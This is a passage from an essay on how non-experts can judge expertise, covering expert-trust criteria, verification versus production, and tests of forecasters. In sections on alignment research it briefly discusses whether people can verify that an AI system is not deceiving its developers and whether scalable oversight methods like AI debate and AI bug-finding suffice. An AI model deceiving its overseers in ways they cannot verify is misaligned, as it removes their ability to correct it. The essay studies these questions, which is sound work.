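Anderson applies the criteria to global warming. Through Wikipedia, she finds a 2004 survey of published papers on climate science. Three quarters of the papers endorsed human-caused climate change or took it for granted, a quarter took no position, and none rejected it. A citizen can find and understand these figures without knowing any physics. The criteria would also have helped viewers of *Anne Will*. According to Grundmann, a quick look at Wikipedia would have shown them that Köhler ran a hospital and had never done research on nitrogen oxide.

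Anderson thinks the many Americans who rejected the consensus were able to use these criteria but not disposed to. She blames irresponsible mass media, social circles divided by party, and a tendency to distrust experts whose findings conflict with one's values.

Her criterion about refuted claims has a gap that she partly acknowledges. She imagines a man who says no fossils link one species to another. A palaeontologist answers with a series of fossils leading from four-legged land animals to whales, and the man repeats his claim. Any listener can tell that he hasn't responded. But if he had falsely said that two of the animals were reptiles, his answer would have had the form of a proper response. So a denier can pass this test by saying something new each time.

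### Levy's objection

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, bases a general objection on gaps like these. He agrees that the criteria describe good experts and that people already use them, but he argues that novices can't use them to settle the disputes in which they most need help.

1. In a lasting dispute, both sides show the outward signs of expertise.
2. Telling which side's signs are genuine takes knowledge of the field, or of how it relates to other fields.
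3. Novices lack this knowledge.
4. So the criteria don't help a novice who is really at a loss, or who already trusts the wrong side.

Levy compares such a novice to an "epistemic trespasser", an expert who judges questions outside his own field, such as a virologist who decides whether the benefits of a lockdown outweigh its economic costs. Philosophers generally regard trespassers as unreliable. Levy reasons that if experts do badly outside their fields, novices can hardly do better.

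The comparison is inexact because the virologist judges the disputed claim itself, while a novice who learns that a tobacco company pays one of the experts has not judged anything about lung cancer. Levy replies that the novice must still decide how much the payment matters, which takes expertise. Whether he is right depends on which source of evidence the novice uses.

Levy is most convincing about performance in argument. An industry that wants to cast doubt on a finding can hire skilled debaters, and he expects them to debate better than genuine experts who haven't practised. Credentials can also mislead in a lasting dispute. Frederick Seitz, an ally of the campaigns that cast doubt on inconvenient science, had been president of the National Academy of Sciences, so Anderson's scale would have placed him near the top if he had spoken about his own field. A novice might notice that he was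 speaking outside it, but climate science draws on physics and many other disciplines, and Levy argues that it takes expertise to say where its boundaries lie.

Agreement among experts is harder to dismiss. Those who reject a consensus often concede that most experts are against them, but attribute the agreement to groupthink. The novice then has to judge whether the experts are independent enough. Levy points out that scientists must rely on each other constantly, since a biologist can't retest the theory of evolution before each experiment. The healthy amount of reliance varies between fields, and outsiders don't know what it is.

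In the bridge example, the council was told how often the second engineer would agree if the clay was sound and how often if it wasn't. A real council wouldn't have these figures, but it might not need them exactly. Thirty further experts who each multiplied the odds by only 1.1 would together multiply them by about 17. This works only if each expert adds evidence beyond what the earlier ones provided. The dissenters allege that the experts are all following the same few leaders, and if so, the later ones add nothing.

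Levy's argument about interests is strongest when both sides have something to gain. Climate sceptics say that climate scientists need grants and prestige, and scientists do sometimes put publication ahead of truth. Levy claims only that a novice can't establish how the pressures on the two sides differ, not that they are equal. If just one expert has a financial interest, the objection is much weaker, and the novice can reasonably prefer the other expert.

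On track records, he argues that people in lasting disputes also disagree about what counts as success. Researchers have estimated that the recession after 2008 led to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America and more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in richer countries. Others have found that deaths from all causes tend to fall in a recession. If experts can't agree on how many people a past recession killed, a novice can't use their past statements about it to decide which to trust.

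He also considers a mechanic who replaces brake pads. A track record of fitting pads that work shows that the mechanic can do the job, but not that the old pads needed replacing, so the driver still faces the usual problem with credence goods.

### Where good trust comes from

Levy thinks the criteria extend trust that people already have. Someone who trusts the major universities will trust their graduates, and someone who trusts a television channel will trust the experts it invites. He says that viewers of Fox News and readers of *The New York Times* respond to the same kinds of cues, such as a caption that gives a speaker's job. People who end up trusting the wrong experts usually do so because they started from unreliable sources, not because they skipped a check.

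Some evidence supports the claim that people already use such criteria. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, compare Goldman's list with the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier's review of how people assess messages. Mercier found that people consider a speaker's past performance and incentives, and how many others agree. But this evidence concerns messages in general, and the two philosophers note that nobody has systematically studied how novices choose experts. They also report that people regularly fail to be this careful, so Levy may be too quick to assume that most people apply the criteria as well as they can.

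His account doesn't explain how anyone first comes to trust the right sources. If every check relies on earlier trust, a person who started with good sources was lucky, like Hardwig's patient who happened to find a good doctor.

Track records withstand Levy's objection better than the other sources do, because a visible success can create trust where there was none. The people in Santa Fe need no prior trust in astronomers to see that the sky has gone dark. Levy himself says he can tell when ChatGPT is working and when it has broken down, although he has little hope of understanding how it works. He also accepts that a record of repairs can help someone choose between two mechanics.

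He replies that when a track record is easy to read, people have usually used it already and the dispute is over. This is probably true, but it limits his conclusion. Lasting disputes are the ones the criteria failed to settle, so they don't show how often the criteria succeed elsewhere. For example, people can easily choose an astronomer over an astrologer to predict the date of an eclipse, partly because the astronomer's track record is so plain.

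It is harder to say how far such trust extends. A novice can see that tomorrow's weather forecast is usually right, which gives him some reason to trust climate scientists, since weather and climate models share much of their physics. But he has to take the shared physics on someone's word, and a sceptic will tell him that predicting rain on Tuesday is nothing like predicting temperatures in 2100. Goldman's chain from proven experts to their students and colleagues has the same problem, and it weakens with each step away from what the novice has seen.

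Levy would rather change the novice's surroundings than teach the novice. When people began trading with strangers, governments and trade associations found ways to vouch for sellers. He wants something similar for information, so that reliable sources reach more people and genuine experts are easier to notice than charlatans. This could help people who now trust the wrong sources. But somebody has to decide which sources are reliable, and they will be novices in most fields themselves. Levy acknowledges that governments and companies would be tempted to abuse this power.

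### When the experts rely on track records too

Novices often rely on a scientist's reputation among colleagues, who can assess her track record better than novices can. In *Track Records*, Huang uses a computer simulation to show that this can go wrong even when everyone's record is complete, accurate and public.

Simulated scientists try to find out whether a coin lands heads 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of the time. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and updates her opinion, with a random error that is larger for some scientists than others. She then mixes the result with the average opinion of the colleagues who have the best track records. Some scientists rely mostly on their own tosses and others mostly on colleagues. Some listen only to the top 5 percent, and the most open-minded listen to the top half.

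The track record is a scientist's average score for predicting the next toss. If she gives heads a probability of 0.3 and the coin lands tails, she scores $1 - 0.3^2 = 0.91$. If it lands heads, she scores $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$. Huang measures a scientist's reputation by how much other scientists, especially those who are good at picking out respected colleagues, seek her opinion. Huang compares this community with one whose members rate each other in the same way but form their opinions only from their own tosses.

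On average, over 600 runs of 100 rounds, the scientists who listened to the best performers had less accurate opinions than those who worked alone. Their reputations were also a much poorer guide to who was accurate. In the early rounds, some scientists have good records by luck. Others adopt their opinions, and their errors spread before the records become informative.

Afterwards it is hard to tell the scientists apart, because they hold nearly the same opinion. If a coin lands heads with probability $p$ and a scientist predicts $q$, her average score is

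$$1 - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2.$$

For a coin with $p = 0.7$, a scientist who predicts 0.7 scores 0.7900 on average, and one who predicts 0.72 scores 0.7896. Even if both predict the same tosses, it takes thousands of tosses to distinguish this difference from luck.

Huang tried two remedies. When the scientists waited until round 51 before listening to anyone, their accuracy improved greatly. When half of them chose their informants at random, accuracy improved only modestly, because they sometimes listened to poor performers. Real scientists often can't wait for fifty results, since experiments are expensive and journals may expect them to take prominent findings into account.

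The simulation doesn't directly test Goldman's novice, because all its agents gather evidence and none is a complete novice. The outcome also depends on how the scientists learn. In a similar model by Bruner and Holman, which Huang discusses, agents learn more slowly whom to consult, and the most reliable ones end up observing nature while the others listen to them. So her result shows that public track records can mislead a community, but not how often they do.

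A weak link between reputation and accuracy is also not always harmful. If the scientists have all come close to the truth, a novice loses little by asking one of the less accurate ones. He is worse off if they have settled on an early mistake, because nearly all of them will agree on it and the most respected scientist will probably repeat it.

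## The case that checking is easier than producing

The number 8051 is the product of two smaller whole numbers. You can find them by dividing it by each prime number in turn, starting with 2, 3 and 5, until you reach one that divides it evenly, which is 83, the twenty-third prime. If someone tells you that the factors are 83 and 97, you only have to multiply them to check. You don't need to know the person's method, reputation or track record.

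The gap is enormous for larger numbers. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of the product of two 1,000-digit primes. A computer can confirm the right factors in a split second, but finding them from the product is practically impossible, and the security of the internet depends on that difficulty.

If most knowledge worked this way, the knowledge requirement would hardly matter, because an evaluator could insist on answers he can check and ignore their source.

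### Questions whose answers are quick to check

Computer scientists call a method fast if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length, such as the square or cube. The class P contains the types of yes-or-no question that a fast method can answer. The class NP contains those where every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a fast method can check. One example is "Does this number have a factor between 2 and 89?" For 8051, the certificate is the factor 83.

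More exactly, a type of question is in NP if there are a fast checking procedure $V$ and a polynomial $q$ such that, for every case $x$,

$$\text{the answer for } x \text{ is yes} \iff \text{some } w \text{ with } |w| \le q(|x|) \text{ makes } V(x,w) \text{ accept.}$$

Here $w$ is the certificate, and the bars stand for length. The condition works in both directions, so the source's honesty doesn't matter, since even a cunning author can't write a certificate that makes the checker accept a false "yes".

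Every question in P is also in NP, because a checker who can solve the problem quickly can ignore the certificate and work out the answer himself. Most computer scientists believe that some questions with a fast check have no fast solution. This is the conjecture that P ≠ NP, and nobody has proved it.

Even a proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't show that factoring is hard, since factoring might be one of the easier problems in NP. Factoring 8051 has a shortcut, because 8051 equals $90^2 - 7^2$, or $(90-7)(90+7)$. Nobody has ruled out a shortcut that works for every number.

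Beliefs about how hard a search must be can also be wrong. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each claimed that one of their AI models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns a puzzle with $n$ switches and a list of rules, each mentioning at most three switches. You can check a setting of the switches by going through the rules once. Under the hypothesis, there is some constant $c$ greater than 1 such that every method of finding a setting that satisfies every rule needs at least about $c^n$ steps in the worst cases.

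A method that took $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps would refute the hypothesis but would not count as fast, so disproving the hypothesis would leave P versus NP open. According to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), the two computer scientists who proposed the hypothesis, along with a prominent doubter, were helping to organise an independent review of the claims.

The definition of NP guarantees a certificate only for "yes" answers. If no setting of the switches satisfies the rules, nobody knows a general way to give a short proof of that. This matters when an evaluator wants to know that a bridge or a computer program has no faults.

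### The colour-blind verifier

Some claims can be checked by asking questions even when nobody can back them with a short certificate. Suppose a colour-blind man has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him, and a friend tells him they differ. He holds one in each hand and shows them to her. Then he puts his hands behind his back, decides at random whether to swap the balls, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them.

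If she can see the difference, she is right every time. If the balls are identical, she can only guess, and her chance of surviving 20 rounds is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{20} = \frac{1}{1{,}048{,}576}.$$

The man can mark her answers because he knows whether he swapped, just as the organisers of the Thai test knew which box held the explosive. He has to choose at random whether to swap, since a bluffer could learn any pattern he followed.

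He learns only that she can tell the balls apart, not which one is red or even that they differ in colour, since she may have noticed a scratch. He can't use the rounds to convince anyone else either, because a recording would look the same if the two of them had agreed on the answers beforehand. Computer scientists call this a zero-knowledge proof because the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true.

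The man has judged a difference between the balls that he can't perceive. A defender of the knowledge requirement might say that he has judged only his friend, but her success is also evidence about the balls, because no ability of hers could have helped if they were identical.

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff developed a general theory of such exchanges in the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier who can use only fast methods and random choices. With high probability, an honest prover succeeds if the claim is true and every prover fails if it is false. More rounds make the risk of error as small as the verifier likes. NP covers the simplest case, where the prover sends one message and the verifier asks nothing.

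In a mathematical version of the game with the balls, the prover claims that two networks of points and lines differ in structure, meaning that renaming the points can never turn one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one network, shuffles the names of its points and asks the prover which network the shuffled copy came from. The prover can work out the answer if the networks differ, but can only guess if they have the same structure.

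By asking questions, a verifier can also check a total that would take him far too long to add up. For example, a rule for two switches might be "$x$ or $y$", where 1 means on and 0 means off. The expression $f(x,y) = x + y - xy$ equals 1 if a setting satisfies the rule and 0 if it doesn't, so its sum over all four settings is the number that satisfy the rule. The prover says this number is three.

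1. The prover sends $g(x) = x + 1$, which she says is $f(x,0) + f(x,1)$. The verifier checks that $g(0) + g(1) = 3$.
2. He picks a random number, say 5, and asks her to justify $g(5) = 6$.
3. She sends $h(y) = 5 - 4y$, which she says is $f(5,y)$. He checks that $h(0) + h(1) = 6$.
4. He picks another random number, say 7, and works out $f(5,7) = 5 + 7 - 35 = -23$ himself. This matches $h(7)$, so he accepts.

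If she had claimed four, she would have needed a false line in step 1, because the true one gives a total of three. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so her false line would almost certainly give a false value at a random point, and she would need another false line to justify it. This would continue until the last step, where the verifier does the calculation himself. With 100 switches, he needs about 100 rounds instead of adding up $2^{100}$ settings. The full method also uses curves, and does its arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime.

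In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, proved that interactive proofs exist for every type of question a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical amount of time. One example is who wins from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. An interactive proof lets a verifier check a claim about who wins, even if the verifier could never work out the winner alone.

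The theorem requires an exactly stated claim and a prover who can answer the questions, so a town council can't use it to find out whether a bridge will be good for the town. Some AI researchers have adapted the idea to debates between AI systems before a human judge.

### Christiano and Wentworth on judging research

Christiano thinks people can often recognise good research with much less effort than they would need to produce it. This would help them delegate alignment research to AI systems. He points out that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort the fraudster spent, and that he can tell whether software is useful to him more easily than he could write it.

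He thinks the gap is very large in mathematics, and often in physics and computer science, but small in fields where everything rests on complicated judgements. He puts alignment research somewhere in the middle.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the example of a website like Instagram. A team of engineers takes years to write the site, but anyone can quickly check that it works. This check is incomplete, because a visitor can see that the photographs load but not whether the site stores passwords safely.

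An evaluator can get help finding hidden faults. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike grants that people would struggle to evaluate a large body of AI-written code because it might contain many subtle bugs. But if a second AI pointed out a possible bug, he could judge whether it was real much more easily than he could have found it himself.

Wentworth argues that checking isn't easier than producing in general. His counterexample is writing a computer program that eventually stops running. This is trivial, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. For example, a short program can test each even number above 2 and stop when it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Nobody knows whether this program ever stops, because nobody knows whether such a number exists.

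Wentworth concludes that people get the intuition that checking is easier than producing from NP, which contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. The accurate claim would then be that checking is easier than producing when checking is easy, and he finds this much less impressive.

Checking a claim about a number like 8051 can be harder or easier than producing it, depending on what the producer shares. Anyone can multiply two primes and announce that the result has exactly two prime factors. A person who receives only the result has to factor it to check the claim, which is harder than multiplying. If the producer also provides the factors, 83 and 97, checking is easy. Much of the disagreement over whether checking is easier than producing is about whether an evaluator can insist on information like those two factors.

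Christiano thinks you can usually reject work that is hard to check and ask for work that is easier to check. He compares asking for a program that halts to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If someone brings a pile of 6.0000001 inches, you would need very precise instruments to judge it, but you can ask for a taller one. Likewise, you can send back any program that doesn't obviously halt.

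Sending back every unclear solution protects an evaluator from bad ones he can't follow, but it also makes him reject good ones. The eleventh-century household would have sent back the sketch of the air conditioner. The evaluator may still accept something that only seems clear. Unlike the checker in NP, which rejects every false certificate, a careful reader can believe a false argument in ordinary English.

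Wentworth mainly worries that someone may be looking for such an argument. He says reviewing papers seems easy because reviewers don't have to catch every error. If the penalty for missing one were death, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replies that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that rule either.

They also disagreed about software security. Wentworth thinks it is easier to write secure software than to verify that software is secure. Christiano largely accepts this for software that someone else was free to write however they liked, but says that a correct report of a security hole is easy to verify. If someone doubts the report, its author can prove it by breaking in. Christiano asked for an example of a hole that is hard to recognise even after someone points it out.

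Wentworth replied that a lack of such examples is very weak evidence, because people would mostly fail to notice them even if they were common. He suggested looking in contests for deliberately obscure code. Christiano had looked at some entries in a contest for innocent-looking code that hides an attack, and thought laypeople could recognise the attack fairly quickly once somebody pointed it out. He also suggested looking for faults of intermediate difficulty, such as those that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to recognise. If faults that are almost impossible to verify were common, we'd expect to find many that are merely very hard to verify.

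Christiano's answer doesn't remove the problem, raised by a commenter, that a software owner who fixes every reported hole still doesn't know whether any remain. A working attack proves that the software is insecure, but there is usually no similar proof that it is secure. Each failed search for a hole is some evidence of security, and how much depends on how good the searchers are and whether they want to find one.

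### The household goods

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) says that most of his disagreements with Christiano about AI come from their different views on verification. He considers things he has bought, such as a keyboard, a water bottle, a carpet and a refrigerator. If he researched one of them in depth, he expects he would usually find a flaw that he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Manufacturers have no reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. His example is the single-hose air conditioner, though the 2022 bedroom test left the size of its flaw uncertain.

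He expects the same when people delegate alignment research to AI. They don't fully understand what they want or know what to look for, so they will get work that is bad in ways they don't notice. He thinks there is approximately zero chance that Christiano is basically right about verification, but still a significant chance that people will successfully delegate most alignment work.

In the discussion below the post, he argues that most real problems lie outside NP. Suppose he wants the refrigerator that is best for him by his long-term values. He can't write down a test for this, because his long-term values are not the same as what he says he values or what he chooses. If an AI gave him a mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator was best, he couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions about him were right.

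In another of his examples, a hundred workers each make one part of a product that works only if every part does. The product fails, and a worker who made a backup connector can't tell whether he did his job properly. Suppose each part independently has a 1 percent chance of being faulty. The product then works with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 percent. If it fails, the chance that the connector was faulty rises from 1 percent to only

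$$\frac{0.01}{1 - 0.99^{100}} \approx 1.6\%.$$

If the product works, the worker knows that his part was fine, but if it fails, he learns almost nothing about his part. Someone would have to take the product apart and test the pieces, which might be expensive.

A commenter objected that choosing a refrigerator isn't outside NP in the usual sense, because it isn't a defined computational problem. Counting all the settings that satisfy a set of rules, by contrast, is exactly defined and most likely lies beyond NP because it takes too much computation. If Wentworth could write down a scoring rule that a computer could quickly apply to each refrigerator, he would only have to pick the one with the highest score. But he can't say what he wants, and a faster computer wouldn't help with that.

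The producer faces the same difficulty. If Wentworth can't say what would make a refrigerator best for him, he can't design that refrigerator either. Another commenter accused him of attacking the wrong claim. Christiano says that checking is easier than producing, not that it is easy, and unnoticed flaws in a refrigerator count against Christiano's claim only if building a better one would be easier than noticing them. A third commenter said that Wentworth had misdescribed Christiano, who, for example, thinks hiring is hard because it is hard to verify whether someone is good at a job.

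Wentworth could be right about his house and Christiano right that checking is easier than producing, because both claims can be true of the same product. Suppose a refrigerator takes 10,000 hours to design, and an expert could find its main flaws in 50. Checking then takes 1/200 as long as designing. But a buyer who spends one hour in the shop will miss the flaws, and the manufacturer knows it.

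A commenter also disputed the facts about the house, saying that when he learns more about popular products, he mostly discovers clever features he hadn't noticed. Wentworth says his view is very testable, but that testing it would take a lot of work because somebody would have to research many different objects in depth. Without such a survey, both men are generalising from the products they happen to know.

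Wentworth has a better reply about AI. He says that if people can't verify a property that an AI system must have for them to survive, such as not deceiving its developers, it doesn't help that they can verify many others. His critics answered that developers can test for many kinds of deception and learn something from each test. But the possible loss is so large that partial evidence may not be enough, just as the modest evidence that was enough to choose a plumber was not enough to approve a dam.

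### What a proof assistant checks

Mathematics looks like the best case for Christiano. Even expert readers miss errors in long proofs, but a program called a proof assistant can check a proof mechanically. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, a mathematician writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language. A small core program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. A proof that 8051 is the product of two whole numbers greater than 1 can consist of 83, 97 and their multiplication.

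A person still has to look for unusual axioms, since an author could assume the result he wants. Lean also has a placeholder that lets an author leave a gap in a proof. Both are fairly easy to catch, because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and the placeholder appears on the list.

Judging whether the formal statement matches what its author meant is harder. In Lean, subtraction of counting numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a formula with a minus sign may not mean what a newcomer expects. A theorem can also be true because it applies to nothing. Lean would accept a proof that every odd number divisible by 4 is prime, because there are no such numbers.

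The kernel can't detect these mistakes, because it compares the proof with the formal statement, not with anyone's intentions. Wentworth's imagined proof about the refrigerator would fail for the same reason. But checking the translation is much less work than checking the whole proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a company blog post, describes a release in which anyone checking the translation had to read twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages.

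Lean also guarantees only the proof it receives, which may differ from the one in the accompanying paper. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for the motion of fluids always have well-behaved solutions. In its paper, OpenAI says that solutions can break down, and it also published a Lean version of the proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that an estimate in Lemma 8.6 of OpenAI's paper is stronger than the corresponding estimate in the Lean code. The code therefore doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct.

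Despite the mismatch, Hansen believes that the Lean code contains a solution, though not the one in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If Hansen is right, someone who only wants to know whether the equations can break down can rely on the code, but a mathematician who wants to learn why from the paper has to check its argument herself.

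### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. About 42 percent of the main results came with a Lean version. OpenAI warned that some of the others might contain errors.

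OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them, and that the other two used a construction that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit did, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits experts with spotting the error behind the withdrawals.

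Three of the 722 manuscripts had been withdrawn after one day, but hardly anyone had read them by then, so more than 0.4 percent may be wrong. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of them to be correct or fixable, but thinks some contain errors that may be serious. He is mainly concerned about the results without a Lean version.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. When a result has a faithful Lean version, these failures have no bearing on whether the theorem is true, however many attempts the proof took. But a reader deciding how far to trust an unchecked proof needs to know how often the model produces convincing proofs that are wrong, and a selection of its successes doesn't show that.

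Other mathematicians disagreed about the writing and about the release itself. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had sent them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at were better at citing other people's work. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release began a new era for mathematics. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release a demonstration of power and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

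The mathematician Melissa Lee writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The paper may still be correct, but a badly written proof takes longer to check, and a reviewer who gives up hasn't learned whether the result is true.

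These reactions come from a few people who each read a small part of the release, so we can't reliably estimate how much of it is right from them. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that the independent panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted hadn't endorsed the findings. At the end of November 2026, Infobae was still reporting that more than half of the proofs hadn't been checked in Lean.

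Later in October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. But according to Hindustan Times, OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The physicists said they wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it. Until then, no one else can check it, and they have to rely on OpenAI's word and the committee's reputation.

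Nearly all the people who assessed the manuscripts were mathematicians. Christiano's claim that checking is easier than producing is about people who can do at least one of the two, and it leaves open whether a novice can do either. Lean does the longest part of the work for the novice, who can run it and see that it accepts a proof. But if the theorem concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, he doesn't know what Lean has accepted, and must ask a mathematician whether the formal statement correctly expresses the theorem.

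### Research that neither experiments nor proofs can check

Most research doesn't end in a formal proof. In the fifth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it. He wants to know which parts of alignment research people could safely hand over to AI systems.

In some fields a single number measures success, such as how well a language model predicts the next piece of text, or the duty of a Cornish engine. Carlsmith considers research with such a measure the easiest kind to evaluate.

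He next considers what he calls normal science. Biologists and physicists ask whether an experiment was well designed, what its results mean and which experiment should come next. These questions can't be answered with a single number, but scientists have a fairly strong record of settling them. He attributes this to experiments, which can contradict a theory, and to formal methods, which let people check the mathematics even without a proof assistant. Disputes last longer where experiments are scarce, as in some parts of economics and theoretical physics.

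The remaining category is conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy, attempts to predict the future and some political debates. People have made progress in these areas, but many disagreements persist, and he thinks human judgement has a fairly weak record there.

Carlsmith counts work as conceptual only if nobody can test it by the time they have to judge it. Einstein's general theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't fit this definition because astronomers could check it against the orbit of Mercury. An idea can also stop being conceptual in Carlsmith's sense once people find a way to test it. Some early arguments about how AI systems might deceive people fit the definition, and researchers can now test parts of them.

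He thinks much alignment research is normal science, and that people can probably evaluate it about as well as they evaluate biology. But overall safety plans and arguments about untested dangers are partly conceptual. Alignment researchers already disagree about which human conceptual work is good, so even if an AI matched the best human experts, people would still have to decide which experts to use as the standard.

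An evaluator can also look at the process that produced the work. In Carlsmith's example, you could judge a string theory textbook by studying string theory and checking the book, or by looking into the professors who wrote it. In practice, people usually do both. You often have good reason to think a human colleague is honestly trying to do good research, but you may not have that reason with an AI system, so you have to rely more on checking the work itself.

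Carlsmith doubts that splitting a hard evaluation into small tasks always works. A huge team of average online workers would struggle to judge new research in string theory, even if each person judged only a small piece. The clerk in the bridge example could check a load calculation because each line was ordinary arithmetic. A long argument in philosophy may not break down into steps like that, since the difficulty may lie in deciding whether a concept fits the case.

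His main hope is to start with the research that experiments can check. If AI systems could do that part reliably, they could run many experiments on methods of evaluation and on whether an AI that is honest on checkable questions stays honest on questions that can't be checked. He acknowledges that such experiments are harder to run in fields like philosophy, where people agree less about what counts as good work. The Swiss researchers could test 180 dentists because they had already established that their patient needed no treatment. To test a method of judging philosophy, researchers would need arguments whose quality they had already established independently.

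## Whether a test of predictions can expose someone who knows nothing

Weather forecasts are easier to check than philosophical claims, because we know by the next day whether it rained. They are therefore a good test of how well an evaluator can judge expertise from track records, which Goldman thought might be the novice's best evidence. Can an evaluator who knows no meteorology design a test that real forecasters pass and pretenders fail?

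A tester can expose a forecaster who knows nothing if forecasters may say only "certain rain" or "certainly dry". She dismisses anyone who is wrong once. A forecaster who knows the weather always passes, while one who guesses by tossing a coin survives ten days with probability $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024.

But even the best possible forecaster may know only that the chance of rain tomorrow is 50 percent. A fair evaluator can't reject him for that forecast whether it rains or not, because a rule that rejected it for either outcome would, half the time, reject someone who was exactly right. So a pretender who is tested on only one day can say "50 percent" and pass any fair test.

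### Matching the frequencies

Over many days the evaluator can compare forecasts with frequencies. A forecaster is "calibrated" if it rains on about 70 percent of the days for which he says 70 percent, and likewise for every other number he uses. The usual measure is

$$K = \sum_p \frac{n_p}{t}\,(r_p - p)^2,$$

where $t$ is the number of days, $n_p$ is how often he forecasts $p$, and $r_p$ is the share of those days on which it rains. A perfectly calibrated forecaster scores zero.

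A calibration test exposes many people who aren't trying to beat it. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) quotes the psychologist Philip Tetlock on pundits who made ten-year forecasts between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave probabilities of 65 percent to rosy scenarios that came true 15 percent of the time, and pessimists gave 70 percent to bleak ones that came true 12 percent of the time.

A forecaster can score well while knowing very little. Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One gives a 100 percent chance of rain before each wet day and 0 percent before each dry one, and the other always gives 50 percent. Both get a calibration score of zero, which is the best possible.

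The second forecaster has to know how often it rains, but a pretender can sometimes pass without knowing even that. Suppose the evaluator checks only whether the average forecast matches the share of wet days. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, show how to pass this test. The pretender keeps a running total of his forecasts minus the number of wet days, counting a forecast of 100 percent as 1. He starts with 50 percent, then says 0 percent whenever the total is above zero and 100 percent whenever it is below. The total stays at plus or minus one half, so after 100 days his average forecast differs from the share of wet days by half a percentage point, whatever the weather.

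This trick does not earn a good calibration score, because he will sometimes say 100 percent before a dry day. Any fixed forecasting rule can fail in the same way. An opponent who knew the rule and controlled the weather could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50 percent and keep it dry otherwise.

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proved that the pretender can avoid exposure by randomising. Each day he draws his forecast at random, with odds that depend on the record so far. The opponent can study past forecasts but can't react to a draw that hasn't happened yet. With the right odds, the pretender's calibration score almost certainly approaches zero on every possible sequence of wet and dry days.

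### Why a better test doesn't help

In 2003 the economist Alvaro Sandroni proved that a very broad class of tests has the same weakness as calibration. Suppose a test lasts a fixed number of days and its result depends only on the forecasts and the weather. Suppose also that a forecaster who announces the true chances passes with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, whatever those chances are. Then someone who knows nothing about the weather can randomise his forecasts so that he also passes with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, whatever the weather.

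The proof treats the test as a game.

1. The pretender picks a forecasting rule and an imaginary opponent picks the weather. He wins if he passes the test. Both may randomise.
2. Suppose the opponent has to reveal her method of randomising first. Her method gives each day a definite chance of rain, given the days before it. The pretender can work out these chances and announce them. He is now a forecaster who knows the truth, so he passes with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.
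3. By the minimax theorem, a player in a game like this can do as well by choosing first as by choosing second, provided both sides may randomise. So the pretender has a random mixture of rules that does this well against any weather.

In symbols, if $\zeta$ is the pretender's mixture of rules, $s$ a sequence of weather, $P$ the opponent's method and $f$ a single rule, then

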